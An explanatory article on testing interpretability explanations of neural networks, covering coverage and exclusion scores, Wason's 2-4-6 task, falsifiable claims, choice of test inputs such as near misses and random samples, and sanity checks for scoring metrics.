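# Testing what an interpretability explanation rules out

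## What an explanation of a network predicts, and two ways it can be wrong

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not write the computation that training produces, and they usually cannot tell what it is just by inspecting the finished network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

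Much of the work on that gap produces explanations, which are human-readable claims about a network or part of one, such as "this neuron fires on pictures of pets". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: taking it apart, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Validation is hard because a description can fit all the behavior a researcher has observed and still predict a great deal that the network never does.

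### The things explanations are about

When a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number called its activation. The simplest unit is a neuron, which "fires", or is active, when its activation is high. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a new list of activations for each token. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, so researchers also look for other units.

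A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a layer's activations, such as a word's syntactic category or a sentence's length. The researcher chooses the property before looking for it in the network.

With dictionary features, researchers search in the opposite order, finding a direction first and describing it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. A person or another language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

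A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behavior. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated text. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the last B, a second head finds that information, and the model predicts C.

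Extracted rules restate what a network does in a formal vocabulary. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads a string, and ends by accepting or rejecting the string. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted looser rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one of their illustrations, if a Canadian city came up earlier and the current word is "speaks", then "English" becomes more likely as the next word.

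### Explanations as predictors

An automaton accepts or rejects every string over its alphabet, including strings nobody has fed to the network, so it makes a prediction about each one that is either right or wrong. It helps to read less formal explanations the same way. Sharkey and colleagues already define understanding a network partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs".

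*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) turned this reading into a definition for verbal descriptions of neurons. An explanation picks out a set of strings, and it means that, on every test input, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to that set. The explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" strictly picks out infinitely many strings, since phrases such as "the year before 2002" also name a year in the range. In practice, a tester can approximate the set with "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and add inputs such as "pizza" and "$5.75" on which the neuron should stay inactive.

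Every kind of explanation involves two sets of inputs, B and P. Both lie within the explanation's scope, which is the set of inputs for which it is supposed to hold. B contains the inputs on which the network, or the part in question, shows the behavior being explained, and P contains those on which the explanation predicts it will. For a described neuron or feature, B is the set of inputs that make it fire, and P is the set that fit the description. For a probe, B is the set of inputs on which the probe gives a positive answer, and P is the set that have the property it is meant to detect. For an automaton, B is the set of strings the network accepts, and P is the set the automaton accepts. For a circuit, B can be the set of inputs on which the full model shows the behavior, and P the set on which the circuit alone would produce it.

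An explanation is right when B and P are the same set. Two fractions measure how far apart they are:

coverage (recall) = |B ∩ P| / |B|

exclusion (precision) = |B ∩ P| / |P|

Here |B| is the number of inputs in B, and B ∩ P is the set of inputs in both B and P. A coverage test measures how much of the network's behavior the explanation predicted. An exclusion test measures how many of the explanation's predictions come true. Low coverage suggests that the explanation is over-specific, and low exclusion suggests that it is over-general.

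An explanation can also be wrong in both ways at once. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 described as "days of the week". The neuron fired, as predicted, in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evening. It did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, which is in P but outside B (they call this a Type I error). It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which is in B but outside P (Type II).

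Neither fraction means much without the other. If an explanation predicts that a feature fires on every token, P is the whole scope, so it contains B and coverage is 1. But if the feature fires on only one token in a thousand, exclusion is 0.001. An explanation that never predicts firing has a coverage of zero, and its exclusion is zero divided by zero. Friedman and colleagues score that case as a precision of 1, which is sensible because an explanation that makes no positive predictions makes no false ones.

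B depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Huang and colleagues count anything above zero, while others count only the top few percent. The cutoff can change whether an explanation is judged correct. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other monuments, similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions. The description "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore covers nearly all of B if the cutoff is high, but less of it if the cutoff is zero.

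### Six images and a "pets" neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The test set has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only on the first three, so B has three members. The candidate descriptions are "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal".

"Dog" picks out two images, and the neuron fires on both, so its precision is 2/2. Its recall is 2/3 because it misses the cat. "Cat" picks out one image, for a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/3. "Pet" picks out exactly the three images on which the neuron fires, so its precision and recall are both 3/3. "Animal" picks out all six images, so its recall is 3/3 but its precision is only 3/6.

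A third score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, |B ∩ P| / |B ∪ P|. Either kind of mistake lowers it.

| Description | Images it picks out | Recall (coverage) | Precision (exclusion) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

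Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score, so it can't distinguish the right description from one that is far too broad. More pictures of pets would not help, since both descriptions fit every one of them. Precision has the opposite weakness, because it gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" all a 1. Of the three metrics, only IoU scores "pet" above the other descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring metrics for these two weaknesses.

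The example also depends on the test set including the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Without them, "animal" would score 1 in every column. It would still score 1 if three photographs of cars replaced them, because neither "pet" nor "animal" applies to a car. An exclusion test can expose an over-general description only if the test set contains inputs for which that description makes a false prediction.

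### Which test can expose which mistake

Psychologists studied this structure long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a secret rule, and let them propose other triples to find out what the rule was. The rule was "increasing numbers", but many people guessed something like "increasing by 2" and tried triples that fitted the guess, such as 6, 8, 10. Those triples also fitted the real rule, so the answer was yes every time, and people often became quite confident in the wrong guess.

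Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, analyzed the game by comparing the triples that fit the guess with the triples that fit the true rule. These sets correspond to P and B. In Wason's game, P lies inside B because every triple that increases by 2 is an increasing triple. No test drawn from P can fail, so to discover the error the player has to find a triple like 2, 4, 7, which fits the rule but not the guess.

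If the guess stays the same but the secret rule is "consecutive even numbers", P surrounds B, the reverse of the previous case. Every triple that fits the rule also fits the guess, so a player who studies only examples of the rule will never find a counterexample. The mistake shows up only in a triple such as 1, 3, 5, which fits the guess but not the rule. If the rule is "three even numbers", the sets partly overlap and either kind of test can reveal an error, since 1, 3, 5 fits only the guess and 4, 6, 2 fits only the rule. If the guess and the rule coincide, no test will fail, but the player can't be certain that they coincide without trying every triple.

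In these terms, Wason's players ran exclusion tests but no coverage tests. Someone who explains a neuron by studying the inputs that activate it does the reverse, which protects against the error Wason's players made but not against the other one.

Klayman and Ha also show why the source of the test cases matters. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a thousand, and its description fits those tokens plus an equal number on which the feature is inactive. Half of the tokens that fit the description are then counterexamples, so a tester who draws from P will find one almost immediately. A tester who draws at random from the inactive tokens will find one only about once in a thousand draws. Random inactive inputs are an exclusion test in principle, but a very weak one for rare features.

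### One quantity, several names

Which of the two fractions is called precision and which is called recall depends on whether the neuron or the description is treated as the truth. If the description "animal" is used to predict when the pets neuron fires, its precision is 0.5, because the neuron fires on three of the six animals. If the neuron is instead treated as an animal detector, that same 3/6 is its recall. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the choice is arbitrary and that published work has gone both ways, so two papers can use "precision" for different fractions.

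Research on dictionary features adds two more terms. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines "sensitivity" as how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

| Quantity | Score of the description | Score of the unit as a detector | Name in feature research | Test |
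|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept given active) | recall | precision | specificity | coverage |
| P(active given concept) | precision | recall | sensitivity | exclusion |

In the table, P( ) stands for a probability, not for the set of predictions. The term "specificity" can mislead, because an over-general description can have perfect specificity. "Animal" does for the pets neuron, since there is an animal in the picture whenever the neuron is active. In medical statistics, specificity instead means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Barez and colleagues use both "coverage" and "specificity" for experiments that intervene on a network's components. Their coverage is the share of prompts on which the intervention has a sizable effect, and their specificity compares its effect on the target behavior with its effect on other behaviors.

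The name a researcher gives a failure also reflects what they think has gone wrong. If a feature labeled "harmful requests" fires on only half of all harmful requests, one researcher will call the label too broad and another will call the feature insensitive. The fraction alone doesn't show who is right. Either way, anyone using the feature as an alarm would miss half of the harmful requests.

### Why validation so often stops at coverage

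According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate a neuron explanation is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. They prove that this measures only recall. The method is a natural choice because the explanation usually came from those same inputs. It also takes little work, since the raters never have to look at the rest of the data.

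Precision is harder to test than recall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate when a large model such as GPT-4 has to simulate what an explanation predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted firing on every "stop" still got a high score from an automated metric that depends mostly on recall. The paper adds that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

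Some facts about a feature are almost impossible to see from the inputs that activate it. Friedman and colleagues describe absence rules, in which one part of the input suppresses a feature. In their illustration, "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English", even though other Canadian cities promote it. Texts in which Montreal has this effect don't activate the feature, so someone who reads only the activating texts sees Vancouver and Toronto and writes down "Canadian cities".

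Validation can also be lopsided in the other direction, and this may become more common as testers rely on generative models. They prompt a model with the description, have it produce matching images or texts, and check whether the unit responds, so the test cases come from P. The comparison set is usually ordinary data, some of which also contains the concept but isn't labeled for it. Most of these evaluations handle the missing labels with scores that, as Oikarinen and colleagues show, favor descriptions that are too specific. For example, if the pets neuron is described as a "dog" neuron, it will fire on all of a hundred generated pictures of dogs, even though the description is too narrow.

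## Writing down what an explanation forbids

Validation starts with writing down which results would count against an explanation, before anyone runs a test. For example, the claim "this attention head copies names" doesn't specify whether it would still be true if the head copied "Mary" in nine prompts out of ten, or if it also copied "Paris".

Karl Popper made the classic argument for writing down what an explanation forbids. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962, excerpted online as *What makes a good theory?*), he observed that people can find confirmations for nearly every theory if they look for them. He argued that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that someone unfamiliar with the theory would have expected it to fail. He called a good theory "a prohibition" and held that the more it forbids, the better it is.

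### From "this head copies names" to a claim that can fail

Suppose a researcher reads some prompts and notices that one attention head seems to make earlier names more likely to come up again. To test whether the head "copies" words, the researcher needs a way to measure copying. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researcher can ablate the head by replacing its output with its average over many texts. If the score of an earlier word then falls by at least 0.5, the head counts as copying that word. The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, but it must stay the same throughout.

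The claim also needs a scope. It might cover short English texts such as "Mary flew to Paris. Everyone has heard of", where the first sentence contains a first name and one other capitalized noun, and the second stops where either could come next. Without a stated scope, a researcher can always answer a counterexample by saying the claim was never meant to cover that kind of text. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes up the physicist David Deutsch's demand that explanations be "hard to vary", so that nobody can easily adjust them to fit whatever data turns up.

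With a prediction on each side and a failure threshold, the claim looks like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Scope | Two-sentence English texts of the kind above, with single-token names from a fixed list |
| What will happen | Ablating the head lowers the score of the name by at least 0.5 |
| What will not happen | Ablating the head lowers the score of the other noun by at least 0.5 |
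| Failure threshold | On 1,000 new texts, either prediction is wrong more than 50 times |

This version forbids two events: the head failing to copy a name, and the head copying a city or company. The claim is over-general if the head fails to copy too many names, perhaps because it copies only women's names. If the head copies too many cities or companies, for example because it copies any capitalized word, the claim is over-specific. A head that barely passes copies 950 names and 50 other nouns, so both exclusion and coverage are 0.95 on this test set.

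It also helps to decide in advance which results will not count at all. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, has a ledger that marks each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the instrument or the intervention did not work properly, and the researchers never change that verdict to a pass or a fail. For the copying head, an unscoreable text might be one on which the model gives both nouns a negligible score even with the head intact.

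### Behaviors, components and rivals

The table rules out certain behaviors of the head. An explanation can also rule out that some components play a part in a behavior, or that a rival explanation of the behavior is correct. These claims need different tests.

An explanation rules out a behavior by not predicting it. "This head copies capitalized words" doesn't rule out copying "Paris", so if the head never copies cities, an exclusion test on cities will show that the explanation is wrong. The tester only has to run inputs and observe the head, and doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the network.

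Claims about components go further. If three heads are supposed to produce the repeated names between them, the rest of the network should be unnecessary and each of the three should be needed. A tester can check the rest by ablating everything else and seeing whether the model still repeats names. For the three heads themselves, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a minimality condition:

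F(M, C \ {k}) > F(M, C) for every component k in C

Here M is the model, C is the proposed circuit, and F measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's on a chosen dataset. The condition holds if removing any one component makes the match worse. Tests of outputs alone can't establish this, since two networks can behave identically while using different parts. Activation patching, a common intervention in which researchers copy a component's activation from one run into another and measure the effect, can also mislead. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that the effect may travel through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, so a large effect doesn't show that the network ordinarily relies on the patched component.

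To rule out a rival explanation, the tester needs inputs for which the two explanations predict different results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" might detect doctors, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men. More sentences from the same data can't show which it detects, so the tester needs sentences about women doctors and male nurses.

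The copying head has the same problem. In "Mary flew to Paris", "Mary" is also the subject and first noun of the sentence, so a head that copies subjects would pass the whole test in the table. Texts such as "Paris bored Mary" would distinguish the two explanations. It helps to list the plausible rivals beside the claim, each with at least one kind of text on which its prediction differs from the claim's.

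Lan and colleagues describe a real example of this danger. Two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their experimental methods differed.

### Why fitting the positive cases is not enough

In the 2-4-6 game, people guessed a rule that was too narrow, and no triple that fitted their guess could show them the error. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave the game to 29 psychology students. Six announced the right rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The successful students tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, and the unsuccessful ones fewer than four. The successful students also tried proportionally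 more triples that conflicted with their own stated ideas. The ratio of conflicting to fitting triples averaged 1.79 in their group and 0.24 in the other.

Getting a "no" from the experimenter was not enough either. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by 2" and tries 6, 4, 2 will hear that it breaks the rule, but the guess already predicted that. Showing that the copying head ignores commas is a similarly weak test, because hardly any rival explanation predicts that the head copies them.

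It would be wrong to conclude that people should stop testing cases where they expect a "yes". Klayman and Ha show that this is often the best strategy, and that starting from known positives is just as efficient for finding misses. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and its description also fits 1,000 tokens, 800 of which are the same ones. The description then makes 200 false predictions of firing and misses 200 real firings. The tester's chance of finding an error depends on where the test cases come from:

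| Source of the test cases | Error they can reveal | Chance per case |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that fit the description | False prediction | 200 in 1,000 (20%) |
| Tokens on which the feature is silent | False prediction | 200 in 999,000 (0.02%) |
| Tokens on which the feature fires | Missed firing | 200 in 1,000 (20%) |
| Tokens that do not fit the description | Missed firing | 200 in 999,000 (0.02%) |

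Both efficient methods are what Klayman and Ha call positive tests. One starts from the description and the other from the feature, and together they provide an exclusion test and a coverage test. Their advantage depends on the behavior occurring in less than half of the scope and on the description fitting roughly as many cases as the behavior does. Wason's players did not meet the second condition, because far more triples increase than increase by 2. They also had only one known example of the rule, so they could hardly start from cases that fit it.

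Klayman and Ha report that Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed the game by sorting the triples into two named classes, "DAX" and "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Players then treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it, which led many more of them to the solution. Giving "what will not happen" its own line in a claim may work in a similar way.

Wason's result concerns people, who might have been careless, but Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, proved a result about every possible learner. Gold defines a language as a set of strings. The learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. Every string in the language appears sooner or later. The learner succeeds if it eventually names the right language and never changes its answer after that. No learner that sees only positive examples can succeed on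 every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

To see why, consider a smaller class of languages whose strings use only the letter a. L1 contains only "a", L2 contains "a" and "aa", and so on, while L∞ contains every string of a's. Suppose some learner succeeds on all the finite languages. If we show it "a" over and over, it must eventually name L1, because L1 might be the answer. We then show it "aa" until it names L2, "aaa" until it names L3, and so on. Every string of a's appears somewhere in the full sequence, so these are legitimate examples of L∞. But the learner keeps changing its answer, so it never settles on L∞.

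Negative examples remove the difficulty. If the learner eventually sees every string of a's, each labeled by whether it belongs to the language, it can name L∞ until it sees a string that doesn't belong. After that, it names the language whose longest string is one a shorter than the shortest excluded string seen so far. That answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

Some classes of languages can still be learned from positive examples alone. If L∞ were removed from this class, a learner could succeed by always naming the language that ends with the longest string seen so far. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys later work on what can be learned from positive examples. The parallel with interpretability is loose, but someone who describes a feature only from the texts that activate it, and who will consider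 descriptions of any breadth, faces the same kind of ambiguity. Unlike the learner, they can resolve it by running any text they like through the network and checking whether the feature stays inactive.

### How far the field meets the standard

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability relied too much on intuition and striking pictures. Their examples included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Earlier researchers had found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after they reset all the network's weights to random values.

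To show what they wanted instead, Leavitt and Morcos gave four versions of one hypothesis. The weakest was that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to be false. The second predicted only that such neurons exist, and the third that ablating them would lower the network's accuracy. The strongest predicted that ablating neurons selective for curves would lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. A rival hypothesis predicted more damage from ablating directions spread over many neurons. Even the strongest version lacks two lines of the template above. It doesn't predict that accuracy on pictures without curves will stay the same, and it gives no number at which it would fail.

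Six years later, the demands are similar. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including probes and SAEs, clearly meets all three standards. Lin and Liu ask researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions and seven offered no evidence on falsifiability.

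Those counts need careful reading because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them. A follow-up on 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely show whether a section was missing. The seven papers counted as having no falsifiability evidence also include Huang and colleagues' study, which looked for false predictions in GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. The audit seems to measure whether researchers test the assumptions behind their methods, and a paper can neglect that while testing its explanations severely.

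Some researchers now fix their thresholds in advance. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, their decision rule and the smallest difference that would matter before anyone inspected the measurements. The result was the opposite of what they had set out to support. In *Natural Ungrokking*, the researchers had agreed which results would refute a prediction, and two of the seven applicable ones occurred.

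A threshold can still be worthless if the prediction cannot miss it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for a full explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets, so that a claim that misses its threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". McCann built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the comparison of weights was bound to pass. Two more thresholds applied to comparisons of the predicted and measured effects of changing components, but the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. Only the comparison of outputs could fail, and it did, at 1.74 times the permitted error. McCann acknowledges all of this. The component predictions were tested only when McCann applied them to other networks trained on the same task, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69 instead of the required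 0.99.

### The case for looser claims

Olah and Jermyn doubt that more hypothesis testing is what the field needs most. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, they argue that a young science first has to find out which hypotheses are worth considering. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible explanations of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, however carefully they tested each one. Summary statistics can also mislead. In Olah and Jermyn's work on dictionary learning, they made one technique look promising until the researchers inspected the features themselves.

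Olah and Jermyn trust a qualitative finding when it has "the signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or an artifact of the instrument, like the cells that Robert Hooke saw through a microscope. This is a reasonable standard for deciding that something is there. It rules out one rival explanation, that the pattern comes from somewhere other than the network. It can't distinguish "copies names" from "copies subjects", since both would leave equally striking patterns. They also admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

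The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step. Lan and colleagues think interpretability benefited from starting without fixed rules, but believe it now has enough experience to adopt some. Lin and Liu respond to the objection that their demands are premature by saying that authors need only state what their interventions already assume. They are more concerned that these statements will become boilerplate, and they leave it to reviewers to spot the empty ones.

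The same project can also include both exploration and testing, as long as they use different data. A researcher can look at one set of texts without a hypothesis, write down the claim that emerges, and test it on texts that nobody has examined. *Natural Ungrokking* trained three additional copies of its model and left them unexamined in order to test its remaining predictions on them later.

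## Choosing the test cases and the score

Once a claim about a network is written down, the tester chooses inputs to try it on and a score to summarize the results. Either choice can decide the outcome in advance, because almost any explanation will pass on easy inputs, and some scores barely change when an explanation gets much worse.

### Random inputs

A common test set combines inputs that activate the unit with random ones. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of feature descriptions written in a structured language, used 50 activating texts per feature and 50 texts taken from other features to approximate random text. A language model judged which texts fitted each description.

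The activating texts test coverage. The random texts test exclusion, but they do it poorly when the described concept is rare. Suppose a description is true of 2% of inputs, and the feature fires on half of those and nowhere else. Its exclusion is only 0.5, yet false predictions occur on just 1% of all inputs. The chance that 25 random inputs include none of them is

0.99^25 ≈ 0.78

so the test finds nothing wrong about 78% of the time. With 25 inputs drawn from those that fit the description, that would happen only about once in 34 million tests.

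Finding no violations still puts a limit on the violation rate. If violations occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent random trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 25 trials without a violation rule out only rates above about 12%. It takes about 300 such trials to rule out rates above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

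The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. For example, 3,000 clean trials on English prompts don't bound the violation rate on French prompts, or on prompts written to cause a violation. The rate's denominator also matters. If 300 random inputs contain no false prediction, false predictions probably occur on less than 1% of inputs, but if the description is true of only 2% of inputs, exclusion could still be barely above 0.5. To show that exclusion is above 0.99, the tester needs about 300 clean draws from the inputs that fit the description, or about 15,000 from the whole scope.

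Random inputs can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for, and they show how often mistakes happen in ordinary use.

Importance sampling can keep the second advantage while drawing more of the informative inputs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted human raters to check descriptions of image neurons against a whole dataset. With three raters per image, this would have cost about $600 per description, and a small random sample often contained no image of the described concept. They therefore drew more of the images that seemed likely to matter, judging by the neuron's activation and an image-recognition model that takes little compute, and gave those images less weight in the final score to compensate. This reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about one thirtieth of the labels.

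### Near misses

An over-general explanation is most likely to fail on near misses. When researchers test a feature's description, they usually use the feature's activations to pick near misses, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. A description that is too broad tends to include some of these texts, which a correct description would exclude.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) used this design with people. Three annotators each read descriptions of 50 features. Each description came with two texts of similar meaning, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it at all, and the annotator had to identify which text activated it. Someone with useless descriptions would get about 25 of the 50 right.

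Descriptions can score much lower when the inactive texts are near misses instead of random texts. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the same descriptions against both kinds. Their near misses were texts that activated a different feature with a similar direction in activation space. One language model wrote the descriptions, and another used them to predict which texts would activate the feature. The score was AUC, the chance that the second model ranks a random activating text above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For 100 randomly chosen features in Gemma-2-9B, the average was 0.833 with random inactive texts and 0.675 with near misses. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.753 to 0.677. The average was lower with near misses in all eight models they tested, and also when the two language models swapped roles.

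Similar features are a good source of near misses because their descriptions are often identical. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. Of the 722, 101 were labeled "plural nouns". McCann proposes comparing texts where a feature fires but a similar one does not with texts where the reverse is true. If "plural nouns" fits both sets equally well, a judge using that label will do no better than chance at telling them apart. McCann did not run this test and estimates that it would take about 32 times as many judgments per feature as an ordinary score.

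Testing with near misses depends on someone's judgment of what counts as similar. A tester who checks the description "plural nouns" against singular nouns may never learn that the feature fires only in scientific writing. Scores on near misses are also hard to translate into error rates on ordinary text. A description that fails on a third of near misses may still be right almost all the time on ordinary text, if near misses are rare there. The scores of 0.833 and 0.675 for Gemma's features describe different mixes of inputs, so neither is the "real" score.

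### Texts generated from the description

A generative model can produce texts or images from the description, and these make an efficient exclusion test even for concepts that are rare in the available data. But they can't reveal anything the description leaves out, and they depend on which examples the generator tends to produce. A model asked for pictures of pets will produce many dogs and cats but probably few tarantulas.

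When the unit doesn't activate on a generated text, it can be unclear whether the description or the unit is at fault, as with the "harmful requests" feature. Tian and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is worse for dictionary features than for neurons, because a neuron is part of the network, whereas a feature is the SAE's approximation of something in the network and can be a bad one. They therefore give the generator examples of activating texts instead of the description and ask for more of the same kind. If the feature doesn't activate on the new texts, the feature is at fault. This test doesn't evaluate the description, so it helps to diagnose a failure but can't replace the exclusion test.

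Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two remedies for the unlabeled examples of the concept in the comparison set. The tester can have a model label every input, generated or not. Or the tester can use generated inputs only to measure precision, and measure recall on existing data. Huang and colleagues used the second remedy in their study of neuron descriptions that GPT-4 wrote.

### Searching for the worst case

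Some claims allow no exceptions, such as "this probe fires on every request for a weapon". A single counterexample refutes them, so it makes sense to search for one. The tester starts from some input, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the network's behavior moves further from the claim's prediction, and repeats.

Such searches have found failures that ordinary inputs would rarely produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which small, deliberate changes to an input altered the explanation of a network's prediction but not the prediction itself, and another that found SAEs sensitive to such changes. Researchers have also searched for inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model.

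A successful search shows that a failure exists, but not how often it would occur. The input may be a string of characters that no user would type. Such a failure matters a lot if the explanation has to hold against an attacker, and much less if it doesn't. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because a better method might have found a failure. It gives no equivalent of the 3/n bound that applies to random trials without a violation.

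Another way to find test cases is to search for inputs that activate the unit, which might reveal activations that the description misses. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) did this with a model that generates texts to activate a chosen feature. Descriptions based on the generated texts accepted 38% of new activating texts, versus 71% for those based on corpus texts, but the descriptions from generated texts were better at rejecting texts that didn't activate the feature. The generated texts apparently led to narrower descriptions, so they seem more useful alongside corpus examples than in place of them.

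### Two sanity checks for a score

Even with good cases, the score has to get worse when the explanation does. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues checked this for 18 scores. They started with neurons and the concept that best described each one, with a label on every input that contained the concept. Then they damaged the labels in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they deleted each positive label with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too specific.
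- In the extra-labels test, they added positive labels to random inputs until there were about twice as many. This imitates a description that is too general.

A usable score should fall both times. They counted the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to exceed 90% in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and also on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the curve that plots precision against recall), F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and IoU. These are some of the results for real neurons:

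| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall and precision fail as they did in the pets example, because extra labels can never lower recall and missing labels don't reliably lower precision. If a random half of the labels disappears, the neuron still fires on about the same share of the remaining ones, so precision is about as likely to go up as down.

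Most of the other failures occur because the concept is rare. For example, if a neuron fires on one input in 10,000, exactly when its concept is present, doubling the labels creates one false prediction per 10,000 inputs. Accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.9999, because it also counts the 9,998 inputs where the neuron is silent and the concept is absent. AUC has much the same problem, because it compares the active inputs with the huge number of inactive ones. F1 and IoU leave out those 9,998 inputs, so F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 and IoU falls from 1 to 1/2, however rare the concept is.

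AUC can still be useful for the comparison between random texts and near misses, which had about as many inactive texts as active ones. In the simulations, AUC passed both tests when the concept was common. It becomes less reliable when most of the inactive inputs are easy to classify.

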